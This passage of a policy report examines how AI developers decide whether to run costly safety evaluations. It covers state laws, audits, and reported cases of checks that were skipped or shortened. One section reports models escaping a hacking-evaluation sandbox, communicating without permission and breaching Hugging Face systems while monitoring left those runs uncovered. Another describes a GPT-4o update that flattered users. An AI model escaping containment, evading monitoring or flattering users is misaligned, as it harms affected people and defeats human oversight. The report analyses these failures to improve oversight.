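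The laws also leave the most important definition, that of "substantially modified", to the companies. None of the laws includes it in its list of terms, and each requires the developer to explain in its framework how it determines when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Google DeepMind's two conditions do this fairly directly. OpenAI's framework never uses the phrase, and the nearest passage is about when to update its European reports. Under either company's approach, M4.1's product team could argue that a search tool and some extra training fall short of a substantial modification, and no official would have to approve that conclusion before launch. New York is setting up an office in its financial regulator to carry out its law, which has a section on rulemaking, so the state might eventually define the term.

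A company can change its framework too, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Read literally, this seems to let a company loosen its evaluation trigger, release a model the next day, and publish the change and its reasons three weeks later. A court might object to that, and journalists certainly would.

The fines are small compared with the cost of a delay. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the maximum in Illinois and New York as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the worked example, a delay cost $20 million, while the team's share of the harm averted by a full evaluation after a clean quick test was $3 million. Even if the team were certain to be caught and had to pay a $3 million fine itself, it would still skip the full evaluation. Bad publicity is probably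 the stronger deterrent.

### Auditors

Legislators have been reluctant to require outside audits. California considered annual outside audits in an earlier bill, SB 1047, but left them out of SB 53, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. New York dropped an audit requirement while negotiating the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits.

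From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Illinois rules on frameworks and reports. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted ones, and the developer must publish the audit report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

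The auditor checks the company's compliance and doesn't test the model. If the framework requires a full evaluation after a fourfold gain, the auditor can look up the gain and see whether the evaluation took place. If the framework leaves the decision to a committee's holistic judgement, the auditor can confirm little more than that the committee met. The outside review of Anthropic's procedures has the same limitation. An annual audit therefore adds to the legal advantage of a vague rule.

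Illinois partly addresses this by also requiring the auditor to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have enough power. An auditor who found that the head of product decided which versions to test could say so in a published report, even though the company had broken no rule.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

A government could go further and require each leading developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company while it builds its models.

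Outsiders don't know what there is to test, and audits and reports mostly don't solve that problem. An evaluator working inside the company could. With access to the launch calendar, they could notice M4.1 three weeks before its release, while there was still time to act. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they would know enough to make a right to decide meaningful. But NASA's safety staff also worked inside the organization, and they depended on the people they were checking for money and information. A resident evaluator would need to be paid by someone other than the people they check, and would need the power to order tests as well as watch them.

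Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. The eight-week biology trial cost $1.9 million, less than 0.4% of the revenue of the smallest company that the state laws treat as large. Qualified people are harder to find. The Code therefore lets a company go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example by leaving a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. The company must then take the extra uncertainty into account. This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company that offered unattractive terms could end up relying on it often.

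Delay is a more serious objection. Four weeks of testing would take up from a third to more than half of the time between OpenAI's recent flagship releases. Evaluators could save time by starting on earlier checkpoints, which would be easiest for resident evaluators, but someone would still have to check that the final model was not much more capable than the one tested. A company that delays alone may also lose customers to a rival, whereas a rule that binds every competitor mostly moves all their release dates back together. This is a good argument for legislation over voluntary promises, at least where the law reaches all the serious competitors.

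Another objection is regulatory capture, the worry that big companies will ask for rules that they can afford and newcomers can't. The revenue limit in the state laws partly addresses this by sparing small companies most of the work. The European rules are more open to the objection. The experts who led the drafting assumed the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold.

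Evaluators can also end up serving the interests of the companies they examine. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, who will probably want the work again next year. The ban on tying the auditor's pay to the results prevents only the crudest form of pressure. It would be better if a public body assigned the auditors, or if companies had to keep the same one for several years, so that an auditor wouldn't immediately lose a client over a critical report.

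### What the company still decides

| Rule | What the product team can no longer choose | What the company still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Whether a new frontier model gets a full assessment before general release | Whether an update has changed enough to need another |
| EU Code | The same, and whether to look for outside evaluators when the risk may have increased | Whether a change is material, and whether a model is similarly safe |
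| California and New York | Whether to follow the published framework | What the framework says, and which updates are substantial modifications |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The same, and whether an outsider checks compliance | The same, and which auditor to hire |

These rules work best for a new flagship model, which everyone expects and nobody could plausibly call a minor update. They are much less useful for M4.1. In every row, somebody at the company decides whether an update is important enough for the rule to apply, and only the Code suggests keeping the person in charge of risk assessments away from product work. Even under the Code, the AI Office doesn't approve this decision in advance. It receives the company's report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version.

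If the product lead decides that M4.1 is just a feature, the company may write no report on it. The Illinois auditor might still find M4.1, because the law gives the auditor access to whatever is reasonably necessary. An auditor could ask for the launch calendar, compare it with the list of versions the company assessed, and ask who decided about the rest.

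## Companies' own accounts of failures where a costly check was not run

Companies sometimes explain publicly why they didn't run a check, usually after a failure that outsiders could see. Two of the three accounts here come from OpenAI, and the third comes from CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed computers around the world in 2024. The CrowdStrike case shows unusually clearly how a company can release a small update without the tests it would run on a large one, though it doesn't involve an AI model.

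If a company skips a check and nothing goes wrong, it doesn't publish an account of it, so the three cases can show how a check gets skipped but not how often skipping one leads to harm.

### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people were using in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which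 took about 24 hours.

The update combined several training changes, one of which rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before launch, the combined model went through several kinds of review:

- Automated "offline" tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good.
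- A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use. They seemed to like it.
- Experienced staff talked to the model at length. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried more about its tone and style.
- Safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and also looked at high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide.

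None of these tests measured flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not made that work part of the launch process. It had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. It reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and doesn't say whether it red-teamed the April update. Staff expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

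Someone had to choose between good scores and a few testers' unease. OpenAI writes that "we decided to launch" because of the positive signals from users, but does not say which person, team or committee decided. The Safety Advisory Group had no obvious reason to step in, since the framework it oversees does not cover flattery.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it must have seemed. Thumbs-up ratings are one of the measures OpenAI uses in these trials, and it had trained the updated model partly on the same kind of rating. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. The testers' complaint was vague, but it wasn't biased in this way.

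OpenAI mentions no deadline, though it may have had internal ones. Since it had not announced the update, a delay of a week or two would not have broken any promise to customers, and the cost of delay (C in the formula) was probably far lower than for a flagship model. But even a safety officer with no deadline could easily have made the same mistake, because most of the evidence was favourable and the objection was hard to state. The best argument for giving the officer the decision is that they might have been more willing to spend a week finding out what the testers had noticed.

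Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those involving deception or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It wrote that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and let volunteers try some updates early.

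The sycophancy test should catch the same failure next time, and it is quick enough for OpenAI to run on every version. OpenAI's promise about qualitative signals matters more for failures that nobody has thought of yet, but the company did not say who would weigh those signals or how many uneasy testers it would take to delay a launch.

### Monitoring that did not cover the evaluations

In July 2026, OpenAI was running difficult hacking tests on several of its models when some of them escaped the environment meant to contain them. They reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's customer data and products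 were unaffected.

In this case, the slow, costly evaluation was under way, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, as is normal in elicitation. But there was no check on the evaluation itself.

OpenAI already had an automated system that checked models' reasoning for signs of trouble. It covered many of the largest reinforcement learning runs and most of the staff's use of coding agents, which OpenAI had considered the highest-risk activities, but it did not cover the hacking evaluations.

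OpenAI does not say who set that coverage. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed the gap to the company underestimating what the model could do. That explanation is believable, but it does not show who made the estimate or whether anyone questioned it. A research team might have wanted to save computing power, or a safety team might have been rationing a limited budget. The coverage may also have grown one project at a time, without anyone making a decision about evaluations.

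The computing power needed for the expanded monitoring could have played a part, although OpenAI doesn't give it as a reason. The monitoring adds an overhead of 20% to the inference computing it covers (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it), though this figure varies a lot between workloads. The overhead applies to every run, including the great majority in which nothing goes wrong. C in this case is mostly computing power that researchers could have used for something else, and losing it can matter to a team even when it has no launch date.

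OpenAI estimates that its monitoring as of late August, after weeks of work on it, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The system in place in July might have done worse. Still, a day is much longer than the minutes staff need to stop a run.

Staff also had to act on an alert, and they had already missed some chances:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent communicating without permission and reaching the internet when it should not have.
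- On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to unauthorised communication between agents. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team made repairs, and the evaluations resumed.

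OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand what the communication meant, although others in the company had seen signs of it weeks earlier. Vaughan found something similar at NASA, where reviewers had formal authority but lacked the information they needed to use it. Putting the head of safety in charge of the July decision would have changed little if nobody had told them what had happened in May and June.

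In June, the staff on call could let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since changed the default, so when its new system raises its most severe kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This rule would have applied in June if the system had rated the alert that severe. OpenAI also says it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but it doesn't identify those people in its summary.

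The new coverage rule includes evaluations, but it still depends on someone judging whether a model is as capable as Sol. If Pachocki's explanation is right, OpenAI got this kind of judgement wrong before. OpenAI went further with its Astra models by requiring monitoring whenever they use tools, which leaves less to estimate.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI also slowed its research. Right after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that involved executing code or using tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, and it also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

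The Hugging Face incident was only part of the reason. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it, and also cited Astra's hacking ability. According to Fortune, the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI announced the pause while the evidence about Astra was still preliminary, so it deserves some credit for acting early.

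OpenAI says the security work was very costly and delayed its research. The gap between GPT-5.6 and Astra was no longer than usual, so there is little sign of a delay in the release dates. The work may have delayed later models, particularly any that depended on the large run. A company can probably tolerate a pause in research more easily than a missed launch, so the August pause is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do in the last week before a release.

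The second pause began after an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot service on 20 September, although it should have had no access to the live internet. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that this could not happen and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt, according to a company report quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the affected run. It then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and run its own attacks on the system again.

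According to OpenAI's November account, that pause lasted until 1 October. Three weeks later, the company described its new defences in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. They include offline environments for training and evaluation, and OpenAI tested the boundaries of these environments by having its strongest models attack them. The general press reported the resumption only then, for example in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

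In June, staff saw agents communicating without permission and let the evaluation run. In September, nearly all work on the best models stopped after one agent visited a chatbot. The new rules may account for the difference, but OpenAI had also just spent two months explaining a break-in to the public, and almost anyone would have stopped the run after that. A better test of the rules would be how staff handle an ambiguous alert a year after the last incident.

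### A content update that took the fast route

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches a customer's computers for signs of an attack. In 2024 the company updated it through full software releases and content updates. CrowdStrike tested each full release with automated and manual checks, then installed it on its own machines, then sent it to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two releases behind. Content updates, which were small files that told the installed software what to look for, went out faster. An automated checker, the Content Validator, examined each file, and CrowdStrike sent it out without a staged rollout.

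CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company uses content updates to respond quickly to new threats. It also stresses that a content update file is configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver". A kernel driver runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's description of the files is accurate, but the part of Falcon that read them ran in the kernel, so a bad file could do as much damage as bad code.

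The error itself dated from a full release on 28 February 2024, which had been through the longer process. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to a new type of content file, whose definition listed 21 fields although the software supplied values for only 20. Nobody noticed because the test files all accepted any value in the last field, so the software never had to read it. The new type passed a stress test on 5 March. CrowdStrike sent out the first real file that day and three more in April, and all four worked.

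On 19 July, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more content updates for its Falcon software. One of them required a specific value in the twenty-first field. The Content Validator passed it because the validator had been built on the assumption that there were 21 values to read. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read the missing twenty-first value, accessed memory it should not have, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines had been affected by then. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

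CrowdStrike says it released the July files because of the stress test in March, its trust in the Content Validator, and the success of the earlier files. The Stack, a technology news site, suggested that critics would sum this up as "it worked last time so this time should be fine". This reasoning resembles the normalization of deviance. The earlier successes were even weaker evidence than in the worked example, because none of the four files had used the twenty-first field, so no number of successes with them could have provided evidence about it.

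A fast route makes sense when attackers are already using a new technique, because each day of testing leaves customers exposed for another day. But the July update was meant to gather information about possible new techniques, and waiting a few hours would probably have done little harm. CrowdStrike had assigned the whole category of updates to the fast route, whether or not a particular file was urgent.

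A trial on one real machine would very likely have exposed the fault, since the crash came as soon as Windows next reported the kind of activity the file was meant to detect. CrowdStrike now tests every new content file and releases it in stages, starting with a small group and waiting before each larger one. It also gave customers more control over when they receive the files and added several technical checks. One check counts the fields when engineers build the software. CrowdStrike wrote it on the day of the outage and had it in use eight days later.

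Neither report identifies anyone who could have ordered more testing in July. As CrowdStrike describes its process, nobody had to decide whether to test more, because the system already treated content updates differently from software releases. The company hired two outside firms to review its code and began an independent review of its whole quality process. The quality review could have covered who approved treating the two differently.

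### Three ways for a check to be missing

| Case | Missing check | Did the check exist? | Who could have ordered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | A test for flattery before launch | No, only related research | Whoever approved the launch, unnamed |
| Hugging Face | Automated monitoring of hacking evaluations | Yes, for other activities | Whoever set the monitoring coverage, unnamed |
| CrowdStrike | A trial of each content file and a staged release | Yes, for full software releases | Whoever designed the content process, unnamed |

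By the companies' own accounts, nobody cancelled a required check in any of the three cases. OpenAI's monitoring comes closest to a skipped test, because the company had a working tool and did not use it on the evaluations. With GPT-4o, there was no test to skip. At CrowdStrike, one category of change did not go through the longer process. That process had also missed the original mismatch, so sending the July file through it would have helped only because a staged release would have limited the damage.

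The GPT-4o launch failure was about sufficiency, one of the four decisions in the opening section. Someone had the results, heard the objection and judged the evidence good enough. Giving that decision to a person outside the product team might have helped. The other two failures were about coverage, and a safety officer who examined only the cases sent to them would have missed both. To catch them, the officer would have needed a list of everything the costly check left out and a reason to reopen each exemption from time to time.

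CrowdStrike's July file is the closest of these examples to M4.1, the hypothetical model that gained a search tool. Both are small changes to a product that has already passed its tests, and both make it do something the tests never covered. A product lead who calls M4.1 a "feature" makes much the same argument as an engineer who calls a file "configuration data".

All the missing checks look easy in hindsight. CrowdStrike could write its field counter in a day because it already knew which fields to count, and OpenAI could see after April 2025 that it needed a test for flattery. The companies don't mention the other checks they weren't running, most of which would have taken time or money and found nothing. Anyone deciding beforehand has to choose among all the possible checks.

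METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own report on the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, and CrowdStrike was among the advisers who helped OpenAI check its findings. Those investigations mainly cover what the models did. A technical investigator can reconstruct that from logs, but can't learn from them why a manager left the evaluations out of the monitoring budget.

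None of the companies blames a release date. Deadlines may have played no part, and the GPT-4o update seems to have had no public release date to meet. But the companies' silence about deadlines is weak evidence of this, because a company that expects lawsuits has good reason to describe a gap in its process and not mention that a manager was in a hurry. An account may also leave out individuals for innocent reasons, since engineers tend to be more open about mistakes when nobody is looking for someone to blame.

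## Press and staff reports of tests shortened or bypassed

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's reprint of a New York Times report, draws on emails seen by the newspaper to describe an exchange between top OpenAI executives and two employees who worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees say the company then added no safeguards. The executives' emails came months before OpenAI explained the Hugging Face incident, and that explanation did not blame a release date.

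This is probably the clearest public evidence that a launch date influenced a safety decision at an AI developer, because reporters saw the messages instead of relying on someone's memory of a meeting. It is still unclear whether the monitoring the employees wanted would have covered the hacking evaluations in which the models escaped. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). Staff also told the newspaper that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey make many of the daily security decisions, and that chief executive Sam Altman is not closely involved.

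Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives raised the warnings in a letter to Altman on 29 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter.

### The board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

The older cases concern the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI ran jointly. Microsoft says in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) that the two firms set up the board's process in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required one. They agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model was first released or built into a product. The review included finding out what the model could do.

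Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on users in India through its Bing search engine in 2022, without clearance from the board and against OpenAI's advice. The fullest account is a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Madhyamam summarises in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Farrow and Marantz drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, but we can't tell from that total how many people had first-hand knowledge of the India test.

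Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India before the board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that GPT-4 had been through the review process. Both statements can be true if the review came after the Indian test and before the general release. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* criticised Microsoft for not revealing at first that it had tested its chatbot in India.

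If these accounts are right, the trigger for a review worked. People knew that GPT-4 needed one, and OpenAI reportedly objected, but Microsoft had the model and could release it in its search engine. A review board can't hold back a release if a company can launch the model without the board's approval.

OpenAI's board of directors didn't hear about the test from Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account of his brief removal in 2023. It also reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The directors could have avoided this problem by asking the safety board directly for its decisions.

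### Who may declare a model exempt

The most important case on the question of authority is a dispute about a later model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, an update of GPT-4. Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer during the dispute, described it in a recorded deposition shown at the Musk trial in May 2026. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. A lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth (Peters 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*), and she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

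Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) reports that she found Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing". According to TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, a weaker source, she then made sure the model went through the board anyway.

By Murati's account, the model nearly received an exemption because of one executive's remark about what another department had decided, though perhaps nobody skipped a review. A written exemption, signed by a lawyer and sent to the safety board, would have prevented the confusion.

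The lawyers' opinion is also an odd way to settle the matter, because lawyers can judge whether the agreement with Microsoft required a review of this model, but not whether the model was more dangerous than the last one. Like the hypothetical M4.1, GPT-4 Turbo was an update to a model that had already been through the process.

Murati questioned the exemption even though, as head of technology, she presumably had launches to worry about. This doesn't fit the simple version of the theory, in which the people responsible for the product want less testing. She could check Altman's claim with one conversation because he had attributed the decision to the lawyers. If he had said that he personally considered the update too small to review, she would have had nothing to check and would have had to argue with her boss. Under OpenAI's current framework, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether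 doubtful cases are covered.

Murati gave this evidence under oath, which gives it some weight. But Musk runs a competitor, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* notes that he stood to gain if the lawsuit held OpenAI back. Murati now runs an AI company too. Altman may also have misunderstood Kwon, hearing a qualified answer as a yes. Murati's testimony about Kwon establishes only that his account differed from Altman's.

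In April 2024, Microsoft researchers in Beijing published a model called WizardLM-2, apparently without asking for an exemption from testing. Microsoft took it down because they had missed a required testing step. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* cites an employee familiar with the process, who said that the company's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication. This rule has no exceptions, but the researchers were still able to publish on their own, and taking a model down doesn't recover the copies that people have already downloaded.

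### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the evaluations for catastrophic risks into a single week. The article cited three anonymous people familiar with the matter, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." The sources said that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, that some safety staff felt pressure to rush, and that the company had sent out invitations to a launch party before the tests began.

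An anonymous representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, confirmed that they took one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said that was enough time to finish them. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. The dispute is therefore about whether a week was enough. The representative's admission is some of the best evidence in the article because he was otherwise defending the company.

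Before that week, the team had also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. This preparation probably made the testing much faster, but it helped the Safety Advisory Group less. The team had warned the group in advance that it would have little time to analyse the results.

In April the representative and company leaders, including Murati, had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a good idea because a bad result would then have meant launching a slightly worse product instead of losing the whole launch, so people had less reason to play it down. OpenAI could have gone further by launching the earlier version on the planned date and giving the testers another month with the final one. This would have removed most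 of the conflict between the tests and the launch date, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have considered it.

Two former employees described a wider problem. William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He resigned in February 2024, so he was probably talking about launches before GPT-4o. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on long-term risks, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint is serious, but it isn't specifically about the tests.

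### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

Complaints continued after the promise of more time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts six months of testing for GPT-4 with a few days for o3, a comparison that most coverage repeated. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

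The comparison between o3 and GPT-4 exaggerates how much testing GPT-4 received. The Financial Times (2023) interviewed some of GPT-4's outside testers and found that each had spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, which is at most about one week of full-time work. Measuring how much less testing o3 received would require the hours that experts spent on it, which OpenAI doesn't appear to have published. But adding more testers can't make up for all the lost time, because testers need time to follow up surprising results and to test the model again after engineers fix a problem.

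Even the longer schedule had a gap like M4.1's. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor who tested GPT-4, told the Financial Times in 2023 that the system was "frozen" and asked what would happen if it got access to the internet. At the time, OpenAI was connecting the model to outside services through plug-ins, which it said it had tested before launch.

Another complaint in 2025 was that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, Borgmann's blog summary of the Financial Times report, mentions it briefly. OpenAI answered that the earlier checkpoints were essentially the same as the released models, and that automation had made its testing faster. This may well be correct, but someone has to check it. OpenAI could run the same automated tests on the earlier checkpoint and the released model and publish the difference,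 which would take hours. A large difference would be a reason to repeat some of the slower tests.

Sherwood News interviewed other people who had done red-teaming for OpenAI, and most of them thought the company took safety seriously and had a robust process. They were in a good position to judge their own part of it, but would have been less likely to know whether someone had cut another team's time or what the company did with the findings.

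Chief executives also influence the pace of testing at other companies. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) relays a report in The Verge that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sped up the testing and release of R1, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft was slower with Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI. Microsoft's red team had reported "ugly" findings, and Microsoft offered the model only to selected customers. Neither decision proves that a test was inadequate.

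### Releases without a safety report

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. TechCrunch (2025) noted that in 2023, before a summit on AI safety, OpenAI had called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the site that system cards are the industry's main tool for describing what testing was done, but that each company decides whether and when to publish one.

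A few weeks earlier, Google had similarly released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as "experimental" before publishing a safety report. Google said it had tested the model before release and would publish the documentation later, which it did.

The lack of a report on GPT-4.1 does not prove that OpenAI skipped any tests. OpenAI may have run every relevant evaluation and decided that writing them up wasn't worth the trouble. But outsiders couldn't distinguish that from running no tests at all.

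The two labels are also poor guides to danger. A model that is "not a frontier model" falls short of the best ones available, but it can still be more dangerous than anything its maker has fully tested. An "experimental" model is unfinished, but people can still misuse it. Whoever chooses the label may therefore be deciding whether a model is covered without looking at any evidence of risk. This also matters under OpenAI's current framework, which automatically covers frontier models but leaves smaller updates to someone's judgement.

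Such labels now matter less than they did. A large developer must publish a report with any new model that California's law covers, whatever the company calls the model. Google DeepMind's current rules would not exempt a public launch just because the model was labeled "experimental".

### Is there still a preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026, but an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The Next Web added the denial on 18 August and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. By then, an incident database run by the OECD had already recorded the closure as fact. The entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026),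 carries a notice that AI generated its summary.

The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. The Next Web says nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks, such as biology and hacking. OpenAI says these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who used to run the preparedness team, now works on the risks of self-improving AI.

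Who can order a full evaluation, and whom that person answers to, matters more than whether OpenAI still has a team by that name. The people responsible for biology and hacking still function as safety staff if they answer only to Jain and Jain has no launch date to meet. If they also answer to the head of a product, they are closer to NASA's safety staff, who depended on the managers they were checking. OpenAI's statement supports the first reading but doesn't rule out that they also report to a product head.

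The change could even help, because a central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, as The Next Web acknowledges. OpenAI also slowed work on Astra in early August, after the reported closure, so somebody there could still act on a danger sign. But the new structure makes it less clear who should evaluate M4.1. The biology specialist would cover its laboratory manuals and the hacking specialist may cover its search tool, and each could assume that the other had checked M4.1.

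OpenAI has closed or merged other groups with related jobs, including Leike's team in 2024 and a mission alignment team, whose seven members moved elsewhere in the company, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Even if every task is reassigned, repeated reorganisation makes it harder for a product lead with a doubtful case to know whom to ask.

### How far to trust these reports

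| Case | Who says so | Decision at issue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India | One named witness under oath, plus The New Yorker's interviews and documents | Release before a review |
| GPT-4 Turbo | One named witness under oath | Coverage |
| WizardLM-2 | One anonymous employee on the rule, and Microsoft's removal of the model | Release before a check |
| GPT-4o | Three anonymous people, and a company representative who confirmed the week | Duration |
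| o3 | Eight anonymous people | Duration |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI, on the missing report | Possibly coverage |
| Monitoring of tests, 2026 | Two anonymous employees, and emails that reporters saw | Coverage of monitoring |

None of these cases is clearly about sufficiency, the decision to stop testing after a quick test finds no problems. In the worked example, the product team and the company disagreed only on that decision. Reporters are also least likely to hear about it, because nobody may notice that the company never planned a full evaluation. A tester who wanted a month and got a week, by contrast, has a reason to complain.

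Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell whether the three people from 2024 are among the eight from 2025, so it would be a mistake to count them as eleven. Readers also can't tell whether a source ran the tests or heard about them from a colleague. The sources had good reasons to hide their names, and the newspapers presumably know who they are.

Reporters also look for conflict, and an evaluation that took as long as the testers wanted isn't news, so the articles can't show what share of tests companies cut short. Reporters do sometimes cover stopped launches. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of an updated Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. That counts against the idea that OpenAI always puts the release date first,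 though the company was under intense scrutiny at the time.

Most of the cases involve OpenAI or its partner Microsoft, but this doesn't show that their rivals test more, because OpenAI has had a run of public departures and a lawsuit that put former executives under oath. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is as short as the testing windows in the Financial Times report, and this became known without a leak.

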